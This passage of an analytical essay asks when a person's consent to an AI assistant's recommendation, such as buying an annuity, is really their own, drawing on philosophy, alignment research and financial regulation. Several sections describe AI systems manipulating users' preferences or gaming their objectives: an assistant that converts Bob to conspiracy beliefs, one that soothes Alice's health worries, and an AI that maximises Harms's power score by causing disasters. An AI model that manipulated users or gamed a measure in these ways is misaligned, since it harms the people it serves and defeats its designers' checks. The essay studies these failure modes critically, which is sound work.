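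The economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their criterion, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. He discusses a patient, Thomas, who will be happy with his decision whether or not he has an operation. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden notes that if Thomas's later satisfaction is the measure, any nudge that changes his decision makes him better off by his own judgment.

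Sugden doesn't think the doctor has changed Thomas's preference, which depends on what the doctor has drawn his attention to. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a summary of the exchange, preferences that depend on context can't be used to decide which context to adopt. Sugden considers the idea of a latent preference, free of any context, psychologically ungrounded. The evidence that people often form preferences on the spot suggests he is right, at least about someone with only a vague worry about money.

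A controlled experiment may not avoid this circularity either. *Transformative Treatments* (Paul and Healy, 2018) is about causal inference, but its argument also bears on consent. In a randomised experiment, the untreated group shows what the treated people would have been like without the treatment. If the treatment radically changes the people who receive it, the two groups no longer match, and researchers can't detect the mismatch by comparing outcomes. Parenthood is a standard example. It often reshapes people's core preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. If parents and non-parents rate their lives equally highly, they may be using different standards.

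A single conversation about annuities is unlikely to change anyone that much, but several years with an assistant that handles their money and constantly praises security might. If its users then report more satisfaction than people without the assistant, it may have served them well, or it may have taught them to value what it provides.

*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* argues that when a choice would transform the person making it, even attempts to persuade them rationally are much less likely to be justified than we usually think.

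### Agreeing to influence in advance

Some people want an assistant to influence them. A person who knows that they panic when markets fall might say, "If I try to sell everything, argue with me," or ask for daily reminders to fill in a tax return. If the assistant later argues with them or reminds them, it is carrying out their own plan, so pressure that would otherwise be objectionable seems acceptable.

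The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away arguably supports her autonomy. Still, a way that didn't involve manipulation would be better, and she never asked to be manipulated. The friend knows what she wants from her earlier decision, but not which methods she would accept.

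Agreement in advance should therefore cover only the subject and methods that the person had in mind. Faden and Beauchamp treat consent as authorisation, which requires people to understand both that they are authorising something and what it is. Someone who clicks "accept" on terms that mention "personalised recommendations" has hardly authorised a month of daily pressure to buy an annuity. Agreeing to hear a sales pitch also isn't agreeing to buy, so the purchase needs separate consent. And if the assistant talked the person into accepting its influence, that agreement raises the same doubts as the agreement to buy the annuity.

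Deception is harder to authorise, because describing a particular lie in advance stops it from working. People can agree in general terms, as participants in some psychology experiments do when they accept that the researchers may mislead them. But they have to agree beforehand. *How to save honesty in human subject research* (Blog of the APA, 2024) points out that a person can't consent to deception retrospectively. If an assistant explains after buying the annuity that it had exaggerated the danger of running out of money, and the person says they don't mind, they may be forgiving it, but that doesn't make their earlier consent valid.

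### Whether the adviser's intention matters

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's the most significant of those that focus on the influencer. It is unclear whether an AI system has the necessary intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. Such an algorithm could end up using methods that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

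Philosophers have proposed several ways to treat influence by systems that lack intentions. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that these systems don't manipulate anyone. Michael Klenk characterizes manipulation as influence used without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the other person, which also describes the influence of an algorithm built only to raise sales. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. One could also hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care.

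How an assistant came to give someone false information affects who is to blame, but it often makes no difference to whether the person's consent is valid. If a retired person wrongly believes that they can withdraw money in an emergency, they haven't properly agreed to an annuity that forbids it. This is true whether the assistant lied, made an honest error or repeated a misprint from the insurer's leaflet.

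Framing is less straightforward, but it seems to matter that the wording was selected for its effect, as it matters that Jones aimed his bump. If only the effect mattered, wording that arose by chance would cancel consent as surely as wording chosen to get a yes, and we would be back to treating nearly every request as invalid. Selection doesn't require an intention, though. Williams and Carroll found that training on user feedback can favour manipulative replies. If training has favoured certain descriptions of annuities because people say yes to them, those descriptions deserve the same suspicion as ones a salesperson picked on purpose.

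### Which requests each view accepts

The table applies these views to three requests for an annuity, each influenced by an assistant. In the first, the retired person had never heard of annuities and the assistant made a fair case for one. In the second, they knew the facts but would have refused if the choice had been described in different but equivalent words. In the third, the assistant gave them a false belief about withdrawals. The first two rows assume that manipulation cancels consent.

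| View | Fair case for an unfamiliar product | Wording decided the answer | False belief from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation as hidden influence | Valid | Invalid if the person couldn't easily notice the effect | Invalid if the person couldn't easily notice how the assistant misled them |
| Manipulation as trickery | Valid | Valid if the person's beliefs, fears and attention fit the facts | Invalid, though some versions require that the assistant knew |
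| Faden and Beauchamp | Valid | Valid if the choice is still substantially autonomous | Invalid if the person doesn't understand what they are authorising |
| Hanna | Valid | Settles nothing | Invalid |
| Chwang | Valid | Invalid when the stakes are high, until someone removes the effect | Invalid when the stakes are high |
| Cohen | Valid | Can be valid if the nudge benefits the person | Invalid if the assistant deceived them |
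| Director | Valid | Valid, with a possible exception if it steers people away from what they want | Invalid if the assistant deceived them |

The views also differ about a person who says yes only to stop the reminders. On the pressure account, this is manipulation. Faden and Beauchamp would ask how hard it was for that particular person to resist, and Director would generally accept the consent.

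Under all of these tests, a wish that the assistant created can be acceptable if the assistant used accurate information and good reasons. Only Sunstein's test is hard to apply in that case, because the person had no earlier preference against which to judge the result.

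## Tests of whether a request is the person's own

Judging whether influence has cancelled someone's consent requires facts that a conversation log doesn't contain, such as whether they would have made the request anyway and how much the assistant changed what they wanted. The four main tests are to compare the request with what the person would have asked for without the advice, check whether any version of the person would object to the result, measure how far their preferences have moved, and find out whether they approve later. Some of these tests wrongly count good advice as cancelling consent, while others fail to detect skilful manipulation.

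### What the person would have asked for otherwise

A request fails the counterfactual test if the person would not have made it without the assistant's advice. Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the advice, so one has to compare two similar groups. Let p₁ be the share of people who make the request after getting the advice, and p₀ the share who make it without the advice. Of the requests that follow the advice, the share that people would not otherwise have made is at least

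(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned people to different ways of choosing a book, so their figures are suitable for the formula. With the persuasive chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% on the ordinary search page. The formula gives (61.2 − 22.4) / 61.2 = 0.63, so at least 63% of the people who chose a sponsored book with the chatbot would not have done so on the search page.

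An example with 1,000 people shows why this is a minimum. About 612 choose a sponsored book after talking to the persuasive chatbot, and about 224 would have chosen one on the search page. If the chatbot puts nobody off sponsored books, all 224 are among the 612, and it has changed the choices of the other 388, or 63% of the 612. If it instead puts off 100 of the 224, only 124 of the 612 would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, and it has changed the choices of 488, or 80%. Both cases produce the same two rates, and the true share could be as high as 100%. Because the samples were limited, the minimum could also be between about 55% and 70%.

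The result also depends on how narrowly one defines the request. Some people who would have chosen a sponsored book on the search page would have chosen a different sponsored book, so at most 37%, and probably fewer, would have picked the same book anyway. Similarly, a retired person might have asked for an annuity without the assistant, but not for this annuity or such a large one.

The choice of baseline matters as well. Using the neutral chatbot, where 26.8% chose a sponsored book, gives lower figures than using the search page:

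| Chatbot | Minimum share, compared with the search page | Minimum share, compared with the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 63% | 56% |
| Persuasive with warning and labels | 60% | 52% |
| Persuasive, hiding its intention | 45% | 34% |

The neutral chatbot is the better baseline for measuring persuasion alone, because the comparison with the search page also includes any effect of shopping by chat. With annuities, the baseline could matter far more. Suppose 60 of 100 retired people ask for an annuity after an assistant recommends it. For those 60 requests, the minimum is 83% if 10 people would have asked without any assistant, and 50% if 30 would have asked after an assistant simply listed the available products. If a salesperson would have persuaded 70, the formula gives a negative number, so the minimum is zero.

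Even with a good baseline, the test can't show which people the advice affected. In the imaginary group of 1,000, a shop that refused all 612 orders would turn away up to 224 people who would have bought a sponsored book anyway. If it accepted them all, it would fill at least 388 orders that the chatbot had caused.

An assistant could get closer to a person's own answer by asking what they want before advising them. This would work well for someone with a settled wish. But someone with only a vague worry may form a preference on the spot, so their answer might depend on how the assistant asked.

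The most serious problem is that requests that result from good advice fail the test. In the experiment with two investment providers, the people the chatbot steered to the better one would not have chosen it otherwise, so their requests fail, just like those of the people it steered to the worse one. The test can also miss bad influence. If an assistant falsely tells someone who would have bought an annuity anyway that they can withdraw money from it in an emergency, their request passes even though they don't understand what they are buying.

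### Whether any version of the person would object

Advice can also change the preferences by which a person judges the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model of an AI system's decisions replaces the usual fixed reward function, which scores each event, with a family of reward functions, R_θ. Here θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the AI can change both the world and θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

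In one example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores an exposure at −100, but a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0 and each exposure counts as whatever Bob scores it at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises this total will therefore convert Bob whenever it has at least three steps, although he didn't want that at the start.

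Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system, most of which differ in which version of the person does the scoring. They propose one that avoids choosing between versions. It relies on a criterion they call unambiguous desirability, which a policy meets if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. (A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation.) In symbols:

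EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here π is the policy, π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and EU_θ is the total score that version θ would expect to give. Applying the criterion requires a list of every version of the person that the AI could bring about, and the scores each would give. If several policies meet the criterion, the objective picks one that no other qualifying policy can improve on for one version without making another worse off. An advantage of this approach is that it does not require adding one version's points to another's, as the total of 100 for Bob did.

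The original Bob would score three exposures at −300, and the converted Bob would score them at +300. Both score inaction at 0. Three exposures therefore fail the test, because the original Bob objects. He would also object to a single exposure, so only inaction passes. A policy fails if any version of the person prefers inaction to it, so inaction itself always passes.

An invented example shows how this would work for a retired person's savings. Each action is scored relative to leaving the savings alone, which scores 0.

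| Version of the person | Buying the annuity | Cutting needless fees |
|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | −2 | +2 |
| After a talk about outliving their savings | +8 | +1 |
| After a talk about dying early | −9 | +3 |

Cutting fees passes, which counts in the criterion's favour because an assistant that followed it could still do some good. The annuity fails, and would fail even if the person had arrived wanting one and scored it +6, because the assistant could have given them the talk about dying early. The criterion covers every version the assistant could produce, not only those it does produce. A more persuasive assistant can produce more versions, so it would have to refuse more requests, including ones it did not influence.

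One could exclude versions that result from bad influence, such as an exaggerated talk about early death. But someone would then have to decide which kinds of influence are bad, and Carroll and colleagues designed the criterion to avoid that decision. Bob's scores don't show whether an influence is bad, because they could equally describe someone who hates exercise until they take it up and then loves it, and many people would welcome that influence. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in their example seem desirable.

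They also suggest that if no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. This is sensible advice for a system that recommends conspiracy theories, but less convincing for a savings adviser, because doing nothing can be costly when someone's money is in the wrong place. The model also assumes that the designer knows how every version of the person would score each result, when in practice the designer would have to estimate the preferences of versions that have never existed.

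### How far the person's preferences have moved

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to limit the amount. Their limits require an estimate of the person's preferences over time, both under the assistant's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where θ_t stands for the person's preferences at that time, E for an average over the ways things could go, and d for a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a total budget B, and no single gap exceeds a cap δ_max.

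Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strongly a retired person prefers a guaranteed income to having access to their money. Without an assistant, they would stay at 40. The designer sets B at 30 and δ_max at 15. One assistant praises guaranteed income a little every month, while another doesn't mention it until month 6 and then makes a strong pitch.

| Month | Gradual assistant | Gap | Late assistant | Gap |
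|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | 52 | 12 | 54 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **42** | | **14** |

The gradual assistant exceeds the budget. The late assistant stays within both limits, although it has moved the person further, and all at once. The total counts a gap again in every month it lasts, so a small, early shift uses more of the budget than a large one just before the purchase. This way of counting may be reasonable for a system that shapes what someone reads every day, but it gives little protection against a single irreversible purchase in month 6.

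Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. A limit on the change since the previous month, say 5 points, would stop the late assistant and allow the gradual one, so a designer worried about both would need all three limits. None of them would help someone already close to a decision, because a person who starts at 49 and buys at 50 only has to shift by 1 point.

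Averaging also hides some influence. Suppose a conversation is equally likely to make a person 30 points keener on guaranteed income or 30 points less keen. The average is unchanged, so the gap is zero, even though the conversation is certain to move them 30 points. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence avoids this problem by comparing the whole range of possible preferences with the range under inaction.

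As with the counterfactual test, the result depends heavily on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If the baseline for savings were a human adviser who would have moved the person to 50 by month 6, the gradual assistant's gap that month would be only 2. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing path is harmful, as in addiction.

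The limits apply to how much a person changes, so a clear explanation can count as much against them as a scare story. Kanwal and Tran add a separate constraint on beliefs: in expectation, the assistant must not make the beliefs that shape someone's preferences less accurate. They suggest measuring the error in a forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gives and the truth, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that they could withdraw money from the annuity in an emergency, when they can't. Their error is 0.3² = 0.09. If the assistant's description raises their estimate to 80%, the error rises to 0.8² = 0.64, and the assistant has broken the constraint. But an assistant could describe the annuity warmly and every alternative briefly without making any of the person's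 beliefs less accurate.

### Whether the person approves later

Kanwal and Tran also propose a test of later approval, which they call reflective endorsement. It requires that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied they then are with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. The test has an obvious appeal, because people often regret things they wanted at the time and are later glad of things they resisted.

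But like Sunstein's test, it is circular if the assistant produced the preferences that θ_T stands for. Suppose the person rates each option from 0 to 10, D is the number of points by which they prefer the alternative, and ε is 1. If the assistant leaves them alone for a year after the purchase, they might rate the annuity 3 and keeping their savings 6. D is then 3, which is more than ε, so the purchase fails. If the assistant instead spends the year praising security, they might rate the annuity 8 and keeping their savings 5. D is then 0, so the purchase passes. The annuity and its payments are the same in both cases, so the purchase passes only because the assistant influenced the person more.

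Carroll and colleagues find the same problem when an AI maximises a person's final evaluation. One exposure is then enough to justify converting Bob, because the converted Bob approves of it. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that it gets better results by soothing her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

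Kanwal and Tran define dissatisfaction as high if the person would prefer a "readily available revision" of what happened, but they don't say which parts of the past count as open to revision. If a designer counted only what the person can still change, no irreversible purchase, such as an annuity, could fail the test. The test makes sense for annuities only if it covers what the person could have done at the time.

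Telling people first how the assistant influenced them might improve the test, but in the sponsored-book experiment that information changed few people's minds, so most of those who had kept their book would still pass. Most of the sponsored choices made after the ordinary persuasive chat nevertheless fail the counterfactual test. The two tests can easily give different results for the same person, who may have chosen a book only because of the chatbot and still be happy with it.

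Relying on the person's earlier preferences avoids the circularity but can hold them to an old ambition. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike the life and score it −10 at every step. The assistant should still encourage him to write poetry indefinitely if it follows his original preferences.

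Another option, similar to path-specific objectives, is to use the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. In the annuity example, the judge would still be someone who rates the annuity 3 and their savings 6. In practice, one could estimate these preferences by asking similar people who hadn't used the assistant. But under this standard, too, an assistant gets no credit for teaching someone to value something they would never have discovered alone.

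Kanwal and Tran intend later approval to be used with their limits on influence. This helps, because an assistant that can't change someone's preferences much can't do much to make them judge more leniently. The combination is still weak for people who were almost indifferent at first, since a small influence can change both their choice and whether they approve of it.

### Scoring an assistant by values it can't change

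A designer might avoid the circularity by scoring the assistant against values it can't influence. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) introduced such a measure as part of an attempt to define corrigibility. The measure starts with a person's power, which is how much better the outcome fits their values when they act on those values than when they act on others picked at random. The values come from a fixed distribution over everything a person might care about, with simpler values more likely, so the assistant can't raise the score just by changing what people actually want.

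Harms illustrates the measure with a queen who orders food from her servants. If they read her body language and always bring her favourite dish whatever she orders, she eats well but has no power, because her orders make no difference. If they ignore her body language and bring what she orders 70% of the time, her power is about 31, where a dish's value can range from −100 to 100. If they always bring what she orders, her power is about 57.

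In a simplified annuity example, suppose half of all possible values favour a guaranteed income, which makes the annuity worth +10, and half favour access to money, which makes it worth −10. Keeping the savings is worth 0. If an assistant explains the choice fairly, people ask for what fits their values, so half get 10 and half get 0, an average of 5. If their requests came from randomly picked values instead, the average would be 0. Their power is the difference between these averages, which is 5. If a pushy assistant gets everyone to ask for the annuity, the average is 0 whether requests come from people's own values or randomly picked ones, so their power is 0.

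This result is attractive because the pushy assistant gets no credit for the requests it obtained. However, the power score doesn't fall if the assistant changes people's actual values. Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power, compared with inaction, by a number between 0 and 1. This number is higher the closer the person's values are to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

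Harms recognised from the start that this factor was too crude. It would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, since they might learn from it and change their values. It could also lead the AI to brainwash people to undo changes it had already caused. A reader added that the AI couldn't protect people from manipulation by others, because it had to keep their values close to what they would have been without its help. The baseline also causes strange behaviour over longer periods, because a user whose AI did nothing would probably replace it with another AI. The new AI might change the user's values, so the first would have a reason to make the same changes itself.

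In November 2025, after conversations with other researchers, Harms described a much worse flaw. The measure subtracts one imagined outcome from another, so an AI can raise its score by making the subtracted outcome terrible. In that outcome, the person's request matches their values. If the AI can tell whether a request matches, its best strategy is to obey the requests that don't match and cause a disaster in response to those that do. Suppose the disaster in the annuity example is losing all the savings, worth −100 to everyone:

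| What the assistant does | Power score |
|---|---|
| Explains the choice fairly and does what people ask | 5 |
| Gets everyone to ask for the annuity, and buys it | 0 |
| Obeys requests that don't fit the person's values, and loses the savings of everyone else | 52.5 |

The score of 52.5 comes from comparing two randomly picked sets of values. Half the time they are the same, and the difference between the two outcomes is 0. Otherwise, the request that the AI obeys is worth 5 on average and the disaster is worth −100, a difference of 105, so the overall average is 52.5. Most real requests fit the person's values, so an AI that maximised this score would ruin nearly everyone it served.

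Harms considered dropping the subtraction. That would remove the reward for causing disasters, but the AI might then serve common or simple values whenever a request was ambiguous. He discarded the formula except as a cautionary tale, and the overview of his work now says the formula "failed catastrophically". He still thinks corrigibility is a good target for AI developers.

The idea behind the measure can still be a rough check, as long as nobody trains an AI to maximise the measure. If a person would have made the same request whatever they wanted, the request is poor evidence of what they want. A developer could test for this by having people with different needs use the assistant and seeing whether they still ask for different things after its advice.

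### The annuity under each test

In a hypothetical case, two retired people each tell an assistant that they are vaguely worried about money. With one, the assistant explains annuities and the alternatives accurately. With the other, it dwells on poverty in old age and hardly mentions the alternatives. Both people ask for the annuity, and both are content a year later.

| Test | What one needs to know | Fair explanation | One-sided pitch |
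|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | How many people ask with and without the advice | Fails if the person wouldn't have asked otherwise | Fails if the person wouldn't have asked otherwise |
| Carroll and colleagues | How every possible version of the person would score the result | Fails if any version prefers inaction | Fails if any version prefers inaction |
| Kanwal and Tran's limits | The person's preferences over time, with and without the assistant | Passes if the shift is small | Passes if the shift is small, or fairly large but late |
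| Later approval | What the person thinks a year later | Passes | Passes |
| Rough check based on Harms | Whether people who want different things ask for different things | Passes if they do | Fails if nearly everyone asks for the annuity |

Only the rough check is likely to separate the two conversations, and even that check can't be used to judge an individual case, because a one-sided pitch that persuades nearly everyone will also persuade some people whom an annuity suits.

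The counterfactual test is probably the most practical for a company with many users, which could withhold the recommendation from a random group and compare how many ask for an annuity. The difference would show how many purchases depended on the advice, and so how much harm bad advice could do, though even a large difference wouldn't prove that the assistant had done anything wrong. An assistant can't run that experiment on one person in the seconds between their agreement and the purchase, and it can't find out then what they will think of the purchase in a year.

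## Rules for professionals who both advise and act

Doctors and stockbrokers were recommending actions and then carrying them out long before AI assistants were. Like AI assistants, they can't run an experiment on a client in the seconds before acting, and the rules that govern them rarely require anyone to establish whether a request was the client's own. Most of the rules control who asks for consent and what the adviser must disclose first. Some newer rules also control what the adviser may recommend.

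### When someone independent has to take part

Medicine usually lets the same person advise and act. A surgeon can recommend an operation, obtain the patient's consent and then operate. The exceptions mostly protect people who take a medical risk for someone else's benefit.

One exception is in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, a set of principles for medical research on people. A patient whose own doctor invites them to join a study may say yes because they need the doctor's goodwill. If a potential participant depends on the researcher in this way, or may be consenting under duress, the current version (2024) requires a suitably qualified person from outside the relationship to seek consent, though the doctor can still run the study.

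Under the same declaration, responsibility for protecting participants never passes from the researchers to the participants, "even though they have given consent". A consent override does almost the opposite, because the person's consent removes the assistant's only restriction.

The other exception concerns living organ donors, who undergo surgery they don't need while another of the hospital's patients waits for the organ. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* on transplant staff requires a programme that uses living donors to appoint an independent advocate, or a team of them, who doesn't routinely take part in transplants. The advocate must know about organ donation, medical ethics and informed consent, and be able to discuss family pressure with the donor. The advocate must also represent and advise the donor, respect the donor's decision, and make sure it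 is informed and free from coercion.

The Helsinki rule has a different person ask for consent, while the transplant rule gives the donor an advocate. For the annuity, an advocate would probably help more. A stranger who only asked "Do you agree to this purchase?" would get an answer that the assistant had already shaped, unless the stranger also explained annuities from scratch.

Good advocates are hard to find, though. Hays writes in *The Independent Living Donor Advocate* that an advocate must be independent of the pressure to perform more transplants yet know enough about transplantation to explain it, and that this balance is difficult to achieve. Annuities have the same problem, because many of the people who understand them best make their living selling them.

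### Selling to your own client

An investment adviser has a conflict of interest when selling a client something the adviser owns. The U.S. Code prohibits an adviser from trading securities with a client from its own account unless it first tells the client in writing and obtains the client's consent. The same rule applies when the adviser acts as broker for the other side of the trade. These provisions date from 1940. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1998), Congress was worried about advisers who placed unwanted securities in clients' accounts.

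A client has to consent to each particular transaction and can't give blanket consent when opening the account. The consent also has to be informed, so the adviser must reveal enough to alert the client to the conflict. What else it must reveal depends partly on how heavily the client relies on it for that trade. In 1945 the SEC's general counsel listed what a client should know, including what the adviser had paid for a security it was selling to the client, the price at which it could resell a security it was buying from the client, and whether a better price was available. US law generally treats a fixed annuity as insurance, so this rule wouldn't cover the retired person's purchase. If it did, and the assistant's owner were selling the annuity, the assistant would have to mention any better rate it knew of.

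The adviser may also make the trade first and ask afterwards, as long as it gets the client's consent before settlement, when the money and securities change hands. By then it can tell them the final prices. But it has to make sure the client understands they are free to refuse, and it can't arrange matters so that they have no choice.

SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, asked the SEC in its letter *Request for Regulatory Relief for Principal Transactions by Investment Advisers* (2025) to let advisers obtain one written consent in advance, which the client could revoke at any time, instead of asking about each principal trade. SIFMA argues that asking every time is a significant burden with no discernible benefit, and that these trades give clients faster execution and a wider choice of securities. SIFMA has an interest in the outcome, but research on permission prompts gives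 its argument some support, because people who see many prompts refuse fewer of them. However, a client who signs one general consent doesn't yet know which securities the adviser will want to get rid of.

A bigger worry is that the rule relies on disclosure. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, disclosure didn't weaken the bank chatbot's influence on investors.

### Approving every trade without controlling the account

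Brokers who earn a commission on each trade have a reason to recommend too many. US courts call this churning and treat it as fraud. The client has to prove that the trading was excessive for their objectives, that the broker controlled the account, and that the broker either intended to defraud them or recklessly disregarded their interests. Control is easy to prove if the client gave the broker formal power to trade without asking, and harder to prove if the client approved every trade.

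The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided *Samuel Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co., Inc. & George Gracis* in 1980. Mihara, an engineer, invested $30,000 with the brokerage firm Dean Witter in January 1971. Gracis, his broker there, recommended investments, and Mihara approved them. The account had 33 transactions that March, and half of the securities it held that year stayed in it for 15 days or less.

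An expert witness measured the trading by its turnover rate, the value of all purchases divided by the average amount invested. The rate for 1971 was 9.3, and courts and commentators had suggested that 6 a year is excessive. Since Mihara had about $40,000 invested on average, Gracis must have bought roughly $370,000 of stock for him. By May 1973 Mihara had lost $46,464, more than he had started with, because he had bought partly with borrowed money and had to keep adding funds. Gracis had earned $12,672 in commissions.

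A jury found for Mihara and the appeals court agreed, holding that a broker has enough control when the client "routinely follows the recommendations of the broker", even if the client consents to each trade. The firm argued that Mihara had received a slip confirming every purchase and its price. The court relied on its earlier decision in *Hecht v. Harris, Upham* that such slips showed a client her individual trades but didn't make clear that there were too many of them. Similarly, if an assistant asks permission for each of fifty small transfers, the person would know about every transfer but might never notice that most of their savings had moved.

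Two years later the same court, the Ninth Circuit, narrowed this considerably in *Follansbee v. Davis Skaggs & Co Inc* (1982). The client, Follansbee, was a Presbyterian minister with an economics degree who had inherited securities worth about $145,000. His broker, Chester Bjerke, traded them often. Follansbee was delighted while they rose and introduced Bjerke to friends as "the boy wonder of Wall Street", but he sued after they fell.

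The trial judge decided that Bjerke had churned the account, but the appeals court reversed the decision. It explained that the wording in *Mihara* was shorthand. Most clients follow a broker they trust, and those who stop trusting the broker find another. The test is therefore whether the client understands enough to evaluate a recommendation and reject one that seems unsuitable. Unlike the client in *Hecht*, a widow who had worked as a housekeeper and tutor before inheriting a small fortune, Follansbee clearly understood enough. He valued his portfolio every week, turned down some of Bjerke's ideas and suggested others. He also gave a false figure for his tax rate so that he could put $10,000 into a cattle-feeding venture against Bjerke's advice.

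Mihara himself might not have qualified as a dependent client under this test. He had two engineering degrees and ten years of investing experience, and one of his former brokers testified that he knew the stock market well.

*Follansbee* also raises the problem of which preferences to judge by. According to Follansbee, he told Bjerke at their first meeting that he wanted to be conservative and protect his capital. Bjerke replied that a conservative approach wouldn't keep up with inflation, and Follansbee agreed to something bolder. In 1969 they agreed to trade even faster. The trial judge found the trading excessive for Follansbee's original aim, but the appeals court judged it by the aim he had later agreed with his broker and found that it fitted. As in Wei Dai and Paul Christiano's disagreement about AI, the outcome depended on which preferences were used.

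### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) explain in general terms how someone can approve every decision without making any of them. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided.

In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can propose one. Some projects are so bad that a boss who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick at random. If the boss finds out what the projects offer, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves whatever he proposes, since on average this is better for her than doing nothing. Suppose the boss finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The subordinate then has real authority with probability

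(1 − E) × e

Suppose a retired person has a 20% chance of working out alone which option is best for them, and the assistant has a 95% chance of knowing what the options offer. The assistant then effectively makes the decision 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95), although the person always has the final word.

The boss in the model also chooses how hard to investigate, and she investigates less when the subordinate is well informed and when their interests mostly agree, because checking is then less likely to change anything. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency shift real authority towards the subordinate. An assistant that is fast, knowledgeable and usually right will therefore gain a lot of real authority over people who are behaving sensibly. This can work well, and is much of the reason for having an assistant. But the boss in the model knows how closely the subordinate's interests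 match hers, while a retired person may have no idea what the assistant's training rewarded.

The model also shows a weakness in *Follansbee*. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the client was capable of evaluating advice, but real authority depends on whether the client knows enough to choose. A retired accountant who could easily compare annuities but accepts the assistant's suggestion without looking keeps control under the court's test, even though the assistant has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. The court had a practical reason for its test, since otherwise a capable investor could keep the profits from a broker's advice and sue over the losses. But people who rely on advice can also lose the ability to evaluate it. Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the way alone after following directions for a year, started out like Follansbee and ended up closer to the widow in *Hecht*.

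### Judging the recommendation instead of the consent

US regulators have since stopped requiring proof of control in their own rules on excessive trading. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, proposed dropping the requirement in *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018). FINRA objected that the requirement in effect made customers admit they couldn't judge their broker's advice, and that it protected dishonest brokers even when the excessive trading was obvious. FINRA also considered the requirement unnecessary, because the regulator would still have to prove that the broker had recommended the trades.

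The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation best interest*, which the SEC adopted in 2019, has no control test, although control still matters when a customer sues for fraud. A broker who recommends a security to an ordinary customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that customer's best interest, given their age, finances, need for ready cash and tolerance of risk. A broker who recommends a series of trades must reasonably believe that the whole series is in the customer's interest, even if each trade seems acceptable on its own. FINRA proposed matching changes to its own rule in a filing published in the Federal Register (2020), and JD Supra's *Goodbye Suitability Hello Best Interest* quotes FINRA's announcement that it had removed the control element.

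For someone in the retired person's position, this is a large change. Under *Follansbee*, a court would ask whether they could judge the advice, whereas under Regulation Best Interest the question is whether the broker had good grounds for giving it. The customer's agreement doesn't excuse a bad recommendation. The regulation therefore avoids most questions about whose request it was, but not all, because a customer's best interest depends partly on their investment objectives, and a broker can influence those, as Bjerke did.

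### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Several proposals would apply similar standards to AI agents. The most detailed is a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that the companies that develop and deploy agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers owe their clients. This would involve at least four obligations:

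- Companies would disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee.
- They would make sure that the agent doesn't steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
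- For certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas such as finance, they would obtain the user's explicit consent before the agent acted.

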